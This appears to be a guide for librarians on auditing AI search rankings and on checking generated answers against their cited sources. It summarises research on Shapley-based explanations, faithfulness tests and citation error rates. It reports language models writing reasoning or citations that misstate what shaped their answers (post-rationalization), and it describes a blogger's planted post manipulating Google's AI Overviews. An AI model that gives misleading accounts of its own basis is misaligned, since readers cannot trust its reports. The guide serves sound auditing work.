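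LIME needs a single number to predict, so it must be adapted to explain a ranking, which is a list. EXS (2019) adapts it to explain why a ranker rates one document as relevant. RankLIME (2023) alters the words of each document in the list separately and compares whole orderings. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) reports that such methods can give contradictory explanations when only their settings change. An auditor can check for instability by running the explanation twice with different randomly altered copies. If the words it ranks as most important change, the explanation is too unstable to use.

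### What a Shapley value divides

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In search, it divides a document's score among the words.

In an invented case, a neural reranker scores Article C for the query *school library closures*. With all three words blanked out of the article, the score is 0. With only "school" restored it is 1, with only "library" 2 and with only "closures" 3. "School" and "library" together give 4, "school" and "closures" 4, "library" and "closures" 5, and all three 8. "School" therefore adds 1 point by itself but 3 points when the other two words are already there. The Shapley value averages these contributions over every order in which the words could be restored:

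attribution of word i = sum over every S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is any set of words without i (including the empty set), |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With three words, the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one word and 1/3 when it holds two.

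| Word | Points added to nothing (weight 1/3) | Points added to one other word (weight 1/6 each) | Points added to both others (weight 1/3) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1.83 |
| "library" | 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| "closures" | 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 3.33 |

The attributions sum to 8, the full score. A reader would naturally take them to mean that "school" accounts for nearly a quarter of why Article C ranks first.

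That is wrong, because Article C's only rival, Report D, scores 4.5, and without "school" Article C still scores 5 and stays first. Removing either "library" or "closures" lowers its score to 4 and drops it to second. To explain the rank, the auditor has to base v on rank, for instance by setting it to 1 when Article C scores above 4.5 and to 0 otherwise. The attributions then become 0 for "school" and 0.5 each for "library" and "closures".

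Three words need only eight scores, but each further word doubles the number, so twenty words need over a million. For whole documents, software therefore has to estimate the values from a sample of word sets.

### Explaining the order of the whole list

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) extended this approach from one document to the whole list. It removes the same inputs from every document at once, has the ranker reorder the documents, and measures how much the new order differs from the original. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of document pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. Users can substitute other measures, such as the position of one document or the order of the top few.

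Suppose Report D's 4.5 points consist of 3 for "school" and 1.5 for "library", and each word is removed from both documents at once. Report D wins 3 to 1 when only "school" is left and 4.5 to 4 when "school" and "library" are left. Article C wins in every other case with at least one word left. With no words left, the two tie, which counts as 0. The formula now gives "school" a negative attribution.

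| Quantity divided | "school" | "library" | "closures" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article C's score | 1.83 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 8 |
| Article C's first place, with Report D fixed at 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Order of the two documents, with words removed from both | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

"School" raises Article C's score but raises Report D's by more, so it works against ranking C above D. An explanation of C's score alone can't show this.

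Heuss and colleagues found a similar difference in an artificial test. They wrote a small hiring model with known biases and had it rank job candidates. When every candidate met the minimum requirements, meeting them could not affect the order, and RankingSHAP gave that feature a value near zero. The ordinary method, which explains each candidate's score separately, still treated it as important. In a library search, the ordinary method may likewise overstate the importance of a word that every result contains.

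RankSHAP, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, measures the quality of the order instead of its similarity to the original. Its standard measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives less credit for relevant documents further down the list. A relevant document in second place earns 63 percent of the credit it would earn in first, and one in third place earns 50 percent. With only two documents, NDCG and Kendall's tau both show only whether the order flipped. In a list of a hundred, a swap at the bottom affects Kendall's tau as much as one at the top, but it barely changes NDCG. NDCG is therefore better suited to auditing what students see first, and Kendall's tau to auditing a list that someone will read to the end.

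NDCG also requires a relevance value for each document. If no one has judged the documents, RankSHAP can use the ranker's own scores. The result then explains the order the ranker produced, whether or not that order was good.

Heuss and colleagues write that their method, RankingSHAP, inherits the mathematical guarantees of the Shapley value, while Chowdhury and colleagues write that it meets none of them. One guarantee is that the attributions add up to the quantity being explained. In the last row of the table, the attributions do add up to the change in Kendall's tau. Chowdhury and colleagues require them to add up to a change in a quality measure such as NDCG, so the dispute is largely about which quantity to explain.

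A librarian can approximate a list explanation from the search box, because removing a word from the query removes it for every document. A three-word query has seven versions with at least one word. She runs each one and notes the new order of the original ten results, treating any that vanish as tied for last. She then calculates Kendall's tau for each version and applies the formula, counting the empty query as 0. The result reflects rewriting, retrieval and reranking together, so she can't tell from it which stage was responsible.

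### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

All these attributions except the eight-score calculation are estimates, and a wrong one looks just like a right one. The basic test is to delete the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the ranking changes:

1. Save the original order and the explanation.
2. Delete the words that the explanation ranks highest, for instance the top three.
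3. Rerun the ranker and measure the change, by Kendall's tau or by the number of places the document falls.
4. Restore the text, delete three words at random, and rerun. Repeat this several times.
5. Compare the two results. If the named words matter no more than random ones, reject the explanation.

The reverse test keeps only the named words and checks whether the document keeps its rank. The two tests can give different results. In the invented case, deleting either "library" or "closures" lowers Article C's score by 4 points, so the deletion test can't separate them. Article C scores 3 with only "closures" and 2 with only "library", so the keep-only test ranks "closures" higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that deletion and keep-only tests can even rank the same two explanations in opposite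 orders.

Deletion tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Text with gaps is unlike the ranker's training data, so the gaps themselves may affect the ranking. If a document makes the same point twice, deleting one passage changes nothing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such tests unreliable for large language models, because a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it is given. It also notes that an unchanged output can count as evidence against the explanation, since the named words evidently weren't needed. An auditor can therefore treat a clear change after deletion as good evidence for the explanation, but has reason to check for repeated passages before rejecting it if nothing changes.

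The main results for both 2024 methods came from tests other than deletion. Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on two standard collections that describe each document with numerical features such as match scores, 46 in one collection and 136 in the other. They compared each method's ordering of the features with a reference order estimated from 65,536 samples. For the three most important features in the 46-feature collection, RankingSHAP was off by 0.1 places on average, RankLIME by 1.2 and the ordinary Shapley method by 2.7. In the 136-feature collection, the errors were 0.7, 13.2 and 24.1 places. The reference values were Shapley values for the whole list, which RankingSHAP is designed to estimate, so the test mainly shows that it estimates them well. Heuss and colleagues advise caution about results that depend on an estimated reference.

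Chowdhury and colleagues tested word-based explanations on 250 queries from each of two collections. They kept the seven most important words from each explanation, scored each document by adding up the attributions of those words it contained, and sorted the documents by score. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this order matched the ranker's. The table gives the results for a reranker built on the language model BERT, on web search queries.

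| Explanation method | Top 10 documents | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

A value of 0.59 means that the explanation put about 80 percent of document pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a hundred documents, RankSHAP orders only about 70 percent of pairs correctly. Even for BM25, whose formula is public, RankSHAP reached only 0.63 on the top ten, partly because its explanation records only whether each of seven words is present, leaving out word counts and document length. These explanations can point an auditor to words worth testing, but they are too inaccurate to establish why one document ranks directly above another. A later section covers whether they help people find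 faults.

Work since 2024 has mostly added cautions. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the Shapley guarantees assume a model returns the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. If a reranker's score for an unchanged document varies by half a point between runs, an attribution of 0.3 from single runs can't be distinguished from that variation. The auditor should score each version several times and report the spread with the average.

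### Rankers built to be readable

A supplier can avoid estimation by choosing a ranker that people can follow, such as BM25 or the ranking generalised additive model (2020). The latter scores each feature with its own curve and adds the results. A librarian could see from the curve for publication date exactly how many points a document loses by being ten years old. Chowdhury and colleagues note that each curve can be reduced to a few straight-line segments with little loss of accuracy. Such models suit features like dates and citation counts better than the meaning of a passage.

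Some text rankers, such as the one in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, first select a few sentences from a document and then score only those. The selected sentences are a faithful explanation of the scoring step, because the omitted sentences cannot have affected the final score directly, but they don't explain why the ranker selected them.

Dense retrieval offers fewer ways to explain a ranking. *IMRNNs* (2026) notes that research has largely neglected the interpretability of dense retrieval. It describes an add-on that adjusts the numerical representations of queries and documents to make matches interpretable, without retraining the underlying model. A library can ask a supplier whether any stage of its ranking is interpretable in this sense, but can't add interpretability from outside the supplier's system.

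### Reasons written by the reranker

Some rerankers are language models that write out their reasoning about a document before they judge it. This reasoning reads like an explanation, and a supplier could display it with no extra work. The model processes the text before giving its judgment, so the text may have influenced that judgment, but it may still leave out or misstate what affected the judgment.

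One way to test whether a reranker's written reasoning affects its ranking is to remove the reasoning. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) trained a reranker to reason first, then forced it to skip that step, and found that it could rank better without the reasoning. The reasoning therefore did affect the order, sometimes for the worse, and the model could evidently judge relevance without it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) corrected each fault it targeted in such reasoning, but reasoning still ranked documents less well than direct scoring in all nine evaluations. Both results concern rerankers that judge one document at a time. Written reasoning has generally done better when the model compares several documents together.

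*Re³Rank* (2026) belongs to that second type. Its training rewards the written text only for improving the ranking, so its developers do not guarantee that people can read it. They have not yet examined whether the text is correct. A supplier that displayed it as an explanation would be showing readers text that was not designed for them.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a different test, for language models that rank summaries and justify the ranking. The tester keeps the texts the same but changes a cue unrelated to their quality, then checks whether the ranking or the justification changes. A librarian with a test environment could change the publisher's name in a record. If the record then ranks higher but the written explanation still mentions only its content, the explanation omits a cause of the higher ranking.

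Evidence from outside reranking is mixed. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), a language model answered 200 questions from sets of documents and named the document whose removal would most change its decision. Removing the documents one at a time showed that it had named the right document for 26 percent of the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that on average, models' explanations of their own answers help others predict what the models will do in altered cases. The explanations misled every predictor in about 7 percent of cases for the most advanced models and about 15 percent for small ones. The average result is encouraging about a model's general behaviour, but an audit usually concerns one result, which may be among the misleading cases.

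Such percentages also depend on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used two automatic judges to assess the written reasoning of twelve models. One judge rated a model 98.9 percent faithful and ranked it first, while the other rated the same model 68.3 percent faithful and ranked it seventh. A supplier's claim that its explanations are "95 percent faithful" means little unless the supplier names the test and the judge.

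Whether a model's explanation agrees with human judgment is a separate question. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) compared the passages that language models marked as relevant in Wikipedia articles with those that human assessors had highlighted. On the 2009 collection, in the most precise setting for GPT-4.1 Mini (the model that Ex Libris names for Primo's assistant), the assessors had highlighted 62 percent of the text the model marked, and the model marked 72 percent of the text they had highlighted. A smaller model marked more than half of the article in about 81 percent of cases, which covers a lot of relevant text but explains little. The models judged relevance and marked passages in response to separate prompts, so the passages can't be read as the causes of the judgments.

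Suppliers may also put short labels beside results. In *Generating Search Explanations using Large Language Models*, Laksito (2025) used language models to write labels naming the aspect of a topic that a document covers, such as "rules" or "equipment" for the query *badminton*. The labels were more accurate and plausible than those from earlier methods. They help a reader choose what to open, and a librarian can check them by opening the document, but they give no information about its rank.

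### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared popular explanation methods on the same models and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered. A librarian who sees two methods give different reasons for the same result may wonder why she should believe either. Disagreement appeared to grow with the complexity of the model, which is a serious problem for search because the most accurate rerankers are also the most complex. A supplier could also try several methods and publish the most flattering explanation.

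Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each method measures. The three rows for Article C give "school" 1.83, 0 and −0.67, and all three are correct. Heuss and colleagues blame much of the confusion on researchers not defining "important". Shanklin and colleagues make a similar argument about faithfulness tests. An explanation can be tested only if it makes a definite claim, and its purpose should determine that claim. If a librarian tells a student "this article is here because of the word *closures*", she is claiming that the article would rank lower without the word, so the deletion test fits. If she says that the word alone was enough, the keep-only test fits.

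Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable when a ranker's inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be accurate for each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. For example, if "school" and "pupils" nearly always occur together, one version of a ranker may rely on "school" and the next on "pupils", with almost no change in the results. An auditor can report such words as a group, or state that the order applies only to the version tested.

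*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Only the supplier can train the model this way, and agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. *Order in the Court* (2021) questions agreement as a standard and cites an experiment in which LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, both tended to pick a word that had contributed nothing as the most important.

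Two methods can still disagree even when they address the same question and use the same rule for removing words. Rerunning the ranker can settle many of these disagreements. If one explanation names "library" as the decisive word and the other names "school", the librarian deletes each word separately and checks Article C's rank. The article falls to second place without "library" and stays first without "school", so she keeps the first explanation and discards the second. If neither deletion changed the article's rank, she would record the rank as unexplained.

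## Checking a generated answer against its sources

Explaining a ranking can show how a document reached the language model, but not whether the answer represents it correctly. Citations allow a more direct check, because anyone who can open the cited work can compare it with the sentence that cites it. The table lists five checks in the order a librarian would make them.

| Check | What the librarian does | What a failure means |
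|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks for the cited work in places that ought to list it | The reference may be invented or garbled |
| Link | Opens the link and compares the title, author and date with the citation | Readers can't check the statement from here |
| Support | Finds the relevant passage and compares it with the statement | The statement may be true, but this source doesn't show it |
| Currency and soundness | Looks at the date, the author and any correction or retraction | The answer may repeat its source accurately and still be wrong |
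| Causal use | Reruns the answer with the passage removed or altered | The statement may come from another document or from the model's training data |

The first four checks need only the answer and access to the sources. The fifth also needs control over the documents that the language model receives. None of them covers a document that the search never retrieved.

### Finding the cited work

An assistant such as Primo's cites records that its search has just retrieved, so the cited works nearly always exist. A chatbot that answers without searching can produce a reference from patterns in its training data, and readers then ask librarians to find it. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* describes a growing number of such requests. A typical invented reference attributes a made-up article to a real researcher and a real journal.

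*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) described invented references as relatively easy to spot. Emilia Marcyk, head of Reference and Discovery Services at the Michigan State University Libraries, finds that they have become harder to spot as chatbots' output has grown more plausible. She told WKAR that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a reference led to a real source, even if it was hard to obtain.

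Nobody can prove that an article doesn't exist, because nobody can look everywhere it might be. But a search can show that the article is missing from a place where it should appear. The strength of that evidence depends on the place. Suppose a student asks for an article by P. Harmon in volume 44, issue 3 of an education journal, pages 211 to 228 (all invented). An empty result in the discovery system is weak evidence, since the index may not cover the journal. Its absence from the journal's own contents list for that issue is much stronger evidence. If the issue ends at page 190, the reference is wrong as it stands.

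The article could still be real but cited with the wrong volume or year, so the librarian also searches for the title as a phrase and checks Harmon's list of publications. If she finds a similar title in another issue, she gives the student the corrected reference. If she finds nothing, she records the places she searched, the date and the result, which she writes as "not found" rather than "does not exist" because her search may have missed the article.

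### Following the link

A program can easily check whether links open. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. For 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of the links opened. The failures came from deleted or moved pages, paywalls, blocks against automated visitors, and pages that took too long to load.

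In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of nine AI search services, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not retrieve about 15 percent of the cited web addresses because of paywalls or missing pages. They excluded these sources from any measure that needed the full text, reasoning that users probably couldn't read them either. But students at a subscribing university can often read paywalled sources. A checking program without the library's login may report a good link as dead, so a librarian should retry failed links through the library's access before counting them as dead.

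A working link may still lead to a journal's home page or an earlier version of the article. Web pages also change after the answer cites them, so the audit record should include a dated copy of each cited page. Onweller and colleagues found that most links led to a page on the right topic, and they warn that this can give readers false trust in the answer's statements.

### Judging support, statement by statement

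One sentence can contain several claims, so the librarian first divides the answer into separate statements that a source could confirm or contradict. She sets aside greetings and remarks such as "this is a complex topic", which need no source. She also adds any context a statement needs from the surrounding sentences, because nobody can check "it reopened in 2024" without knowing what "it" is.

The position of a citation matters too. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer cited documents for the word "novel" and for the book's title but none for "three months", the fact the user wanted. Judged only by its number of citations, this answer would look well sourced.

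The librarian then reads each cited passage and decides whether it fully supports the statement, supports part of it, contradicts it or does not address it. Two measures summarise her decisions. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. These differ from the precision and recall of a search, which are based on the number of relevant documents.

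The table applies both measures to an invented answer about *school library closures*, written from five records.

| Statement | Sources cited | What the librarian finds | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two hundred school libraries closed last year. | Report B | The same sentence | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Most of the closures were in rural districts. | Article A, Article E | A agrees; E is about school buses | Yes | 1 of 2 |
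| 3. Budget cuts caused the closures. | Article A | Budget cuts were one of four causes | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. Pupils' reading scores then fell. | None | Nothing to check | No | None cited |
| 5. Some schools moved their books into classrooms. | Article F | F agrees | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 6. One district reopened six libraries in 2024. | Article F, Report G | F gives the number, G the year | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
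| 7. Volunteers run some of the remaining libraries. | Article A, Report G | Both agree | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 8. State law requires school librarians, and most districts comply. | Report G | G confirms the law but says nothing about compliance | No | 0 of 1 |

The citations fully support five of the eight statements, so citation recall is 62.5 percent. Seven of the ten citations support their statement, so citation precision is 70 percent. An audit needs both figures, because a system can improve one at the expense of the other. If the answer's only citation had been Article F for statement 5, precision would be 100 percent and recall 12.5 percent.

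Both figures depend on rules that the librarian has to write down. She counted two citations as supporting a statement when they supported it only together, and she counted partial support as a failure. If she had split statement 8 into two without changing the answer's text, six of nine statements would be supported, and citation recall would rise to 66.7 percent. Report G would then count as a citation for each half and support one of them, which would make citation precision 8 out of 11, or 72.7 percent.

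Statement 1 counts as fully supported, although Report B dates from 2012 and "last year" in it means 2011. A person or program that compares only the words will miss this, so the date needs a separate check.

Liu, Zhang and Liang used both measures in an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). The services they tested have changed a lot since, so their figures are now of historical interest. Columbia Journalism Review later compared eight AI search engines in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* and judged all of them bad at citing news.

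### Error rates in AI search and research agents

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public services and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. Software split each answer into statements and collected the text of the listed sources. A language model then judged whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements.

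They call citation precision "citation accuracy". Their count of unsupported statements is more lenient than citation recall because it includes only statements that no listed source supports. A statement with the wrong citation is not counted if another listed source supports it. The table shows the six services they tabulated results for.

| Service | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
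|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |

The other three were the ordinary AI search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity, whose citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 68 percent.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The table gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 percent, but the text gives 40.3. The table may be wrong, because the abstract gives a range of 40 to 80 percent for deep research services, which matches the text. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58 percent of those citations were accurate, each answer had three or four accurate citations on average, yet 97.5 percent of its relevant statements had no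 support. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the software had classed as irrelevant to the question. The table is good evidence that services differed widely in August 2025, but a library should not rely on any single figure in it.

In a comparison published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues drew 130 questions from two existing test sets and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 80 percent of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on facts, with 76.8 percent. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, but 47.7 percent of its citations passed the factual check.

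One of their counting rules probably lowers these scores. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in it that had no citation of its own. Models often cite this way, but a writer may intend the citation to cover only the last sentence. Their factual check scored contradicted facts, missing facts and uncertain cases all as zero, so the failure rate isn't the rate of false statements.

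They also varied how many times two of the models could use a search tool. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and topics stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models handle facts less accurately as they retrieve more text. Alternatively, an agent with more material may write more detailed statements, which are harder to support. In either case, a larger number of sources is no reason for a librarian to check a long report less carefully.

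### Error rates in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, a start-up called Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the *Times* article, gives the results for 4,326 searches. The Overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3.

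According to the article, however, the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), gives the same two numbers as shares of all the Overviews compared, correct or not. Among correct Overviews alone, the shares are 42 and 60 percent. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and sources from both periods.

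Webb also reports on a larger set of 1,609 questions answered with Gemini 3. The sources supported 67 percent of the individual claims, but only 39 percent of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported. The second figure is much lower because an Overview averaged three claims and failed if any of them was unsupported.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers are within about three percentage points of each other. Wrong answers in SimpleQA could distort the accuracy figures but not the support figures, which come from comparing an Overview with its own sources. Google's objection that the questions do not reflect real searches applies to both sets of figures,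 and Webb does not rebut it.

The support figures are also weak because Oumi compared each Overview with only the fragments of text that its links pointed to. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other parts of the page. If the supporting sentence was two paragraphs below the fragment, Oumi would have counted the claim as unsupported. Oumi also sells tools for building models that check claims, so it gains from publicity about unsupported ones.

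A university study answers part of Google's objection. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 queries that were trending on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages, and found 11.0 percent unsupported. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0 percent.

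Oumi's rate is three times as high, at 33 percent. The two studies used different questions and checkers and compared the claims with different amounts of source text, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Xu and colleagues also found that an Overview appeared for only 13.7 percent of queries. The newspaper seems to have assumed that an Overview appears for every search, so its estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is probably several times too high.

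### Automated support-checkers

All these audits used language models to judge whether sources supported the answers, since people could not have read so many sources. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) pointed out that earlier research had used such models without knowing whether they could replace human judges. It compared human and model judgments on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions.

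Other studies have since measured how often automated judges agree with people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several language models agreed with one human annotator on 80.4 to 90.2 percent of 102 claims. Two people who both labelled 49 claims agreed on 87.8 percent of them, so the best models agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model's stricter view of overstatement in borderline cases.

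*Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested a language model that sorts citation failures into types. Across five sorting tasks with 200 samples each, Cohen's kappa between the model and the majority of three annotators ranged from 0.788 to 0.879. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*DeepTRACE* reports a lower figure, a correlation of 0.62 between its judge and human labels on 100 support judgements, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. That correlation would correspond to 81 percent agreement if people and the judge had each marked half of the statements as supported. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they report no agreement rate. Webb reports almost no errors by Oumi's checker, but on a sample of only 25 Overviews.

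Even a checker that agrees with people 90 percent of the time can misstate a low error rate. Suppose 110 of 1,000 statements are unsupported, the rate Xu and colleagues measured, and a checker judges 90 percent of both supported and unsupported statements correctly. It flags 99 of the 110 unsupported statements and 89 of the 890 supported ones. The apparent error rate is 18.8 percent instead of 11 percent, and nearly half the flags are false alarms. Tests on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, like those in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, don't reveal this problem.

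A librarian can still save time by using a checker to decide what to read first. She compares every flagged statement with its source and decides for herself whether the source supports it. She also checks a random sample of the statements that passed, because the checker in this example missed 11 unsupported ones. If she wants to publish an error rate, she should base it on her own decisions about a random sample of all the statements.

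*CiteGuard* (2025) notes that language models used as judges can be biased and sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and that they often need the cited passage itself. If the supplier doesn't log the passages given to the model that wrote the answer, the checker has to search the whole document and may miss the relevant paragraph.

### Whether the source is current and sound

A source can fully support a statement and still be a poor reason to believe it. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that placed him first in an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship. According to the Star, he did this after hearing a marketing executive claim that anyone could manipulate AI Overviews this way. A day after the post, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship, an answer that would have passed a check of whether its source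 supported it.

The librarian checks what date the facts are from as well as when the source was published, since a new article may repeat an old figure. She also looks for corrections and retractions, and considers whether the writer was in a position to know. If a fact is disputed or important, she looks for a second source that does not depend on the first. In the invented answer, she would mark statement 1 as "supported, out of date" and look for a recent count of closures.

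An answer with several weak citations is still poorly supported. When Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview answered 1987 and cited three pages. A Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. A reader who opened only the Wikipedia page could have seen 1987 there and stopped checking.

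Generated answers need to be checked against their sources even when the sources are credible. Xu and colleagues found that websites cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than the other results on the first page, but that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. In one of Oumi's searches, the Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall of Fame's own list, which included him.

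### Whether the passage shaped the answer

A citation can pass all four checks even if the cited document had no effect on the answer. For example, a language model can reproduce from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

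Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents in a separate step. Their citations cannot be faithful, because they cannot show where the text came from. Other systems write the citations together with the answer, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them. A library can ask its supplier which method its product uses.

Wallat and colleagues tested a model of this second type, Command R+, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents where the phrases had no relevant context, and ran the questions again. In answers that repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was a random one and 57 percent of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

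The abstract says that "up to 57% of citations" lacked faithfulness, but this overstates the result. The 57 percent is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. It shows that matching words can determine where a citation goes, but it does not measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among its documents.

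They also added a control that the first experiment lacked. They calculated or measured how often the model would have cited each altered document without the planted words, and subtracted that rate. With relevant but previously uncited documents, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9 percent on one based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57 percent, but the model and the counting rules also changed.

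The control mattered most for documents that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen these documents because they were cited, and without planting, the model cited them 100 percent of the time. After planting, it cited them somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, which would look like a severe fault without the control for comparison.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no less prone to post-rationalization than the original model, although the experiment could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points. More accurate answers from a supplier's system are therefore not evidence that its citations have become more faithful.

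### Removal tests

Removing a document is a more direct test than planting words in one. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that works like LIME, but removes sentences from the retrieved text and estimates how much each one influenced the answer. This takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, so the method is better suited to checking a few disputed statements than every answer a library's readers see.

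Like deletion tests for rankings, the method can miss a source if another document repeats the fact or the model learned it in training. If a statement follows from an earlier sentence in the answer, the method also misses the document behind that earlier sentence. Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one, if a pronoun such as "he" then refers to somebody else.

Altering the fact avoids some of these problems. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful system should change its statement or draw on other evidence. A librarian with a test environment that accepts edited records can apply this to statement 1 of the invented answer:

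1. Run the question several times with the original five records, and note how often the answer says "two hundred".
2. Change "two hundred" to "three hundred and ten" in Report B, and in any other record that repeats the figure.
3. Run the question the same number of times and compare the answers.
4. Restore the figure, remove Report B and repeat the runs.

If the answer changes to "three hundred and ten", the number came from the record. If it is still "two hundred" after every copy has been removed, the number probably came from the model's training data. If the number appears in only some runs, she reports how often.

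Most libraries can't edit the records that a supplier's assistant uses. A librarian may be able to approximate removing Report B by setting a date limit that excludes it and asking again. The limit will also change which other records the assistant uses, so this is a weaker test than removing Report B alone. If the answer still gives "two hundred" and cites a record that doesn't contain the figure, she has good reason to ask the supplier where the figure came from.

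### When support is enough

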